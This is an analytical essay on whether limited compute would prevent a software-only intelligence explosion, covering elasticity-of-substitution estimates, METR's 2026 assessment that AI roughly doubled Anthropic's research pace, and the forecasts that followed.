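In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion, though he is not convinced by it. According to the objection, good planning gets more out of each chip only up to a point, after which extra researchers have nothing to run their tests on. Progress would then slow because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the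 last.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training, and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million. That leaves $4.5 billion for research and other training, about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending. These amounts are rough, partly because the investor figures for the last quarter were projections.

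"Experiments" is a loose name for that remainder, which also includes generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, but it gives an idea of how scarce large experiments are. For $4.5 billion, OpenAI could have run about 900 experiments, each a hundredth the size of its final runs combined. If a million AI researchers shared them, there would be one experiment a year for every 1,100 researchers.

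Smaller companies divide their compute in a similar way. Denain and Wu used documents that two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, published before their shares began trading in January 2026. Final runs took 12 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, although OpenAI had spent more than 20 times as much as either. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money.

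Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public be able to see how AI companies allocate their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If most of that 12 per cent is inference for running agents, Anthropic could run many more of them, but only by taking chips from the experiments that test the agents' ideas.

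### A thousandfold increase in AI labour

How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$R=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is labour and *E* is experiment compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two factors of one half give the inputs equal weight, as Davidson does.

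Suppose that *L* and *E* both start at 1, and that AI then raises labour a thousandfold while the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and computing power is below one, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research however many AI researchers there are. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that is half experiments. If the elasticity is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can replace almost any number of experiments.

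Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion point to the rest of the economy, where inputs are usually complements. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. The estimates Davidson collected imply that research could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could not reach the 8-fold initial speed-up that Forethought expects from full automation.

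The elasticity also changes the condition for lasting acceleration. In Jones's equation, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α the weight of labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived three cases:

- If σ is below one, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find.
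- If σ is exactly one, λα must exceed β, which is the condition Forethought used to estimate the return to research.
- If σ is above one, λ must exceed β, because labour no longer needs the chips to keep pace.

With Forethought's central values, the return to research is 1.2 in the second case and 2.4 in the third. In the first case, no plausible return is high enough, though research could still speed up a good deal before reaching the ceiling.

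### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could look at how far the companies substituted chips for researchers.

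The first version of the model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, even a thousandfold increase in labour would add nothing without more compute.

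Both results come from the same shift in spending towards compute. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, and probably can't do without it if its price is rising. Over the decade, the price of a single calculation fell, but the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose because the models grew faster than chip prices fell.

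Neither version is convincing. The first uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The second depends on how many large experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

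*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham and other economists, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive, because the data are poor and it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. The economists suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the two are complements.

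### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more capable. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of typical. Their median guess was six times. If they were assuming the same chips, better researchers alone would speed up research by more than the ceiling of 5.7 times implied by the manufacturing estimates.

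Cleverer researchers could get more from a fixed number of chips by choosing better experiments and stopping the bad ones early. This can help a lot, but the gain is limited. If one experiment in ten teaches a company something useful, choosing better can give at most ten times as many useful results. Choosing well also depends on research judgement, where agents are still weak.

Researchers could also run smaller experiments. They could run a hundred times as many if each were a hundredth of the size, but the results would still have to hold for large models. The results held for Muon, the training rule from the NanoGPT speedrun, but did not clearly hold for the method that Anthropic's weak-to-strong team tried on Claude Sonnet 4.

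Davidson thinks that if AI research strictly needed large experiments, progress would already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection. However, the number of researchers and the total amount of compute both grew enormously over the same decade, which may have compensated for having fewer large experiments. If the stock of chips were fixed, only the number of researchers would keep growing.

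Davidson also points out that efficiency gains let the same chips run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments then both grow as software improves. In the formula, doubling both doubles research effort whatever the elasticity, so there is no longer a ceiling on research effort.

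This reply leaves out an effect that Whitfill and Wu's second version includes. If the company uses the better method to train a more capable flagship model, a frontier-sized experiment also needs more computing power, and the number the company can run stays the same. So the disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models that are well behind the best. That seems likely for faster training code, which does the same calculations in any model, but less likely for a training method meant to improve long, difficult work that small models can't do at all.

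Some research, such as work on scaffolding, doesn't need large experiments. Davidson's main reply is that only one such route has to work, because a company will move its effort to whichever one does. But this helps only if that route yields enough progress, and the gains from self-edited scaffolding seem to run out fairly soon.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by less than tenfold at most, and somewhat implausible that the maximum is below thirtyfold. He bases these judgments on thinking through what such researchers could do and talking to people in the field, not on measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low.

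Davidson also thinks that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. This holds for a tenfold increase, where the two ends of the range give 2.8 and 3.2, but with a thousandfold increase they already give 10 and 32, and with a millionfold increase they give 24 and 1,000. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

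Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Any ceiling that compute places on research speed rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so a limit of 5.7 times today's speed would become about 23 times after a fourfold increase.

AI gives companies a reason to buy more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a fourfold increase in labour alone speeds up progress only 2.1-fold, while a fourfold increase in both labour and compute speeds it up fourfold. Progress from increasing both can be very fast, but it depends on the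 supply of chips.

### Improvements that work mainly in large models

Small experiments may also miss the most valuable improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who argue that pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. At those rates, five years of research would make small models nearly 8 times as efficient to train and the largest ones nearly 100 times.

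If training runs stop growing, some of the gains that came from matching better methods with larger runs will stop too, as Forethought concedes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the return to research would be half the usual estimate. Forethought's central figure would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below what lasting acceleration requires.

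A possible reply is that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have larger models every year. A method that saves little compute at today's size but a great deal at ten times that size is worth working on when the next training run will be ten times larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at the current size. On this view, the record shows only where people searched, and there may have been good ideas elsewhere.

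The history of individual inventions could support either side. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open models, and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. Among the innovations that used a lot of compute, the amount doubled every year. If new ideas require this growth, a company with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind by a factor of 32 in five years. But researchers who get more chips every year tend to use them, even when a smaller experiment would have been enough.

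It would help to take methods that researchers developed under a tight compute limit and test them at several sizes. Past data can't show how productive a search for small-scale improvements would be if thousands of capable researchers had nothing else to work on.

### When human expertise runs out

AI models also learn from data, and much of the best data comes from people. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and start-ups turn real software into training exercises. Both transfer skills that people already have. Once AI is better at research than any person, it can no longer learn research from people in this way and will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

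Better data may also account for part of what looks like progress in algorithms. If many of the measured efficiency gains came from selecting better text and buying better demonstrations, extending the trend means assuming that data will keep improving just as easily. Forethought accepts that this could make forecasts, including its own, too aggressive.

Forethought argues that the loss of human examples will slow progress without stopping it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI can build exercises that lead to better solutions than people have found. It can also think for a long time about a problem and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Learning in these ways is harder than copying experts, but Forethought argues that the added difficulty is about the same at every stage.

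In the earlier example, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If poorer data made every doubling take 50 per cent longer, they would take 18 months, 16.2, 14.6 and so on. Progress would still accelerate, but the infinite series would take 15 years in total instead of ten.

That works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. If it grew by more than about 11 per cent with each step, the steps would stop getting shorter. It might well grow, because unfamiliar ideas may become harder to judge without large experiments as AI research moves further beyond what people understand. Making better examples also takes a lot of compute, so overcoming a shortage of data depends partly on having enough chips.

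Forethought describes a second problem, which it calls a *paradigm tax*. Today's models work well with the transformer because they were trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that involve it. When an AI invents a replacement, its successors will have only a few write-ups to learn from. Current models learn poorly from so little, so they could be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. A company could have its AI generate thousands of worked examples, or find a training method that needs fewer of them. A method that let models learn as efficiently as people do would eliminate the problem.

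The amount of data is less of a problem. Better algorithms usually need less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long.

It is less confident about the period before AI can do all the research. Companies have plenty of computer code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. If skills that models learn through reinforcement learning don't carry over well to new tasks, companies may have to build training exercises for most parts of the job or record their researchers' screens. A shortage of data could therefore delay the start of an explosion more than it slows one already under way.

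### Limits that better researchers can and cannot loosen

An AI that improves its own research can reduce how much compute each experiment needs, waste fewer experiments and generate more of its own training data. It has much less influence over how many chips exist this year. Some behaviors also appear only in large models, so the AI can't observe them in small ones, although it may find better ways to predict them.

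Random variation in training times also limits automated research, because detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. Careful experimental design can reduce the variation, but confirming each improvement will still take more compute as researchers use up the large ones.

Outside AI research, some information takes time to collect, however well the AI learns. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from after four months. Many employers would hesitate to share these recordings, since they could help competitors. Where a skill depends on one workplace, the AI would have to watch the person who does the job there in real time.

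## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Anthropic's progress has sped up despite shortages of chips and data. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

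Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

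Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Even the full version might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

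The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing all its evidence, METR settled on "around twice", and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

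Unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. That reading is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. At that rate, the past year brought about 17 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 23. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

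### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI's part is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. The additive method gives 1.72 when applied to the measured speedup of 1.9. A figure of about 1.7 is therefore reasonable, but both the total speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. AI's effect would be only about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total speedup, and around 2.5 with its high figure of 3.

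The 80 per cent figure is a judgement about the present. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025, and its reasons for believing that AI has since become the main cause are not public.

METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by training compute starting to grow faster. Compute for research experiments is harder to rule out, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to it. In the formula Tadepalli uses, research compute alone would double the rate of software progress only if it were about 4.7 times what the old trend would have supplied. But research compute 50 per cent above that trend would speed progress up by 20 per cent, enough to account for most or all of the acceleration that METR does not credit to AI.

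Hiring could also explain an acceleration, but only if research staff grew faster than before, since steady growth helps keep progress on its old trend. METR saw the staffing figures, but outsiders can't check how it allowed for them. Researchers may also have found an unusually productive direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same effort.

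The index itself may have contributed to the apparent acceleration. If Anthropic trained its models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in the AECI, scores would rise faster than general ability. Scores on many of the index's benchmarks are also close to the maximum. And if progress happened to be slow in the 19 months before October 2025, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

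METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. In a separate update two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers there saw "signs of life". Progress seems to have doubled while people still made most of the important decisions.

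### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
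2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

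METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic already has.

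Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20 per cent above that average, progress at twice the average would be 1.67 times the policy's baseline. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks.

The second condition is also ambiguous. METR's 80 per cent is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause, but 1.7 falls short if AI has to supply a full doubling by itself. Cotra's summary fits the looser reading better, and on that reading she is probably right, or close to it. Because the estimate is so close to two and the range runs from 1.3 to 3, the public evidence can't show whether Anthropic is above or below two.

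Anthropic's evidence has at least improved since the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithmic progress has to triple to raise the total from two units to four. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase.

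Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold increase in progress therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing uplift. Cotra estimates that a tenfold uplift is needed today, but is very uncertain.

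She means that researchers can do everything ten times as fast. That is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models, which is consistent with her figure.

The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates could be inaccurate. If staff overestimate by the same factor as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, their estimate of twelve would fall to eight. Cotra's tenfold estimate depends on the weight she gives to labour. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, doubling algorithmic progress takes eight times as much labour, and tripling it takes 27 times as much.

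Other researchers had found much smaller uplifts believable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold speed-up of all staff activities very unlikely. Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone gave more than a twofold uplift, but others at METR disagreed.

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. She calls her extrapolation naive, and on it superintelligence arrives within a year.

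### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

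They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company has reached this point, roughly, when it would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously had the earliest forecast among them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

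Their forecast combines several methods:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
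| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI's effect is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed progress up any further. Extending the trend in research taste at the current pace still gives 2027, so doubting that the acceleration will compound isn't enough reason to dismiss the forecast. A better objection is that the methods share much of their evidence, such as Anthropic's index and its staff's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Extending the trend in research taste also assumes that models will keep improving at the kind of work where METR still finds them weak.

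The February date is the least convincing. It comes from a model that had assigned the present situation a very low probability, and it relies on the small share of simulated histories that matched. Those histories may have the right speed in November for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's effect to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They discuss why the model failed but reach no firm conclusion.

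METR's finding surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the finding should have surprised nobody, since it matches what the companies had been saying.

### Whether one speed-up leads to another

Even if progress in the year since October 2025 has been twice as fast as before, very different futures could follow.

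- If the pace stays there, the next two years bring four years' worth.
- If the pace doubles every calendar year, they bring twelve.
- If the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth takes six months, then three, and so on. The series runs to infinity by October 2027.

Telling these apart requires knowing whether the pace was still rising during the year. METR's interval for the whole year, 1.5 to 2.8, is already wide, and estimates for each half would be even less certain.

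AI's contribution can grow quickly without changing the overall rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues used values of 1.2 for AI's contribution in May and 1.7 in November. If progress was twice as fast as before on both dates, the other causes made it 1.67 times as fast in May but only 1.18 times as fast in November. AI would have replaced a fading boost, perhaps the early gains from reinforcement learning. This can't go on for long, because once the other boost has gone, any further growth in AI's contribution has to show up as faster progress.

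Davidson tests the case for compounding by splitting the loop into three stages. In the first, a more capable model supplies more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour. He also thinks the last link, from research effort to capability, is slightly stronger than he had believed.

He is least sure of the middle stage, in which extra labour has to raise total research effort even though compute is not growing any faster. A doubling of progress from labour is evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, Cotra's two- to threefold rise in algorithmic progress would already be at or past the most that extra labour could achieve, but it would be well short of that limit at about 0.7, the estimate for manufacturing. A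 shortage of experiments could still start to limit progress a little later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the objection.

METR, which saw the internal data, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a bottleneck could still appear soon afterwards. Davidson concludes that automation is closer than he thought and an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, but that it "still could go either way".

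### Why weak feedback can still double the pace

Cunningham and colleagues estimated by calibration that the strength of the software loop, meaning how much each further gain in capability adds to the speed of research, is about 0.56. This is well below the 1 that would sustain acceleration on fixed inputs. It does not contradict METR's finding, which was an estimate of how fast progress is now.

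Even a loop that weak would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast, within the two- to threefold increase that Cotra infers for algorithms. Such a loop, together with Anthropic's growing supply of chips, could produce roughly what METR observed, after which the rate of progress would stay at the higher level rather than keep rising.

The newer reports of uplift still leave the loop below the threshold, which is a rise in uplift of nearly 17 per cent for each point the models gain on the Epoch index. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and about a twelvefold gain by early November, a threefold rise in about seven months. If the models improved by 14 points a year, they gained about eight points in that time, and each point raised uplift by about 14 per cent. If they improved twice as fast, they gained 16 points, and each point raised uplift by 7 per cent.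 Both figures would be further below the threshold after allowing for chips as well as labour.

This is only a rough check. The two staff reports may be based on different questions, and the threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast efficiency is growing. But the estimates are close enough to the threshold that a moderately stronger loop could change the answer.

### OpenAI and Google

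No comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google seems to exist. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise at OpenAI, but they were looking for gaps in how the company monitors its agents. OpenAI's own figures show how much its researchers use agents, and Google's show savings on particular programs, but neither set compares the rate of progress before and after the company adopted AI.

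Public scores weakly suggest that either OpenAI has sped up too or the AECI exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic had doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year while OpenAI stayed at 14, Anthropic would have gained 14 points on OpenAI in twelve months. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have started ahead, or Anthropic may have a larger lead in models it has not released.

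### Figures that would settle more of the question

METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Companies could help outsiders a good deal by publishing:

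- index scores for internal models, with the date staff first used each one, to show whether the pace is still rising
- quarterly compute for final training runs, experiments and research agents, and quarterly numbers of research staff, to separate AI's effect from that of other inputs
- yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, with pretraining and post-training listed separately
- results on a fixed set of difficult tasks that the company does not train on, including some that need judgement
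- trials in which randomly chosen teams keep the previous model for a few weeks after others get the new one
- forecasts of a model's scores made before training, alongside the actual results

The trials would probably be the most informative, because they would measure how much one more step in capability adds to research. They would also be the most disruptive, since some teams would have to work with a worse model. Companies could publish most of the other figures as ratios to an earlier year, which would show the pace of progress without revealing the methods behind it.
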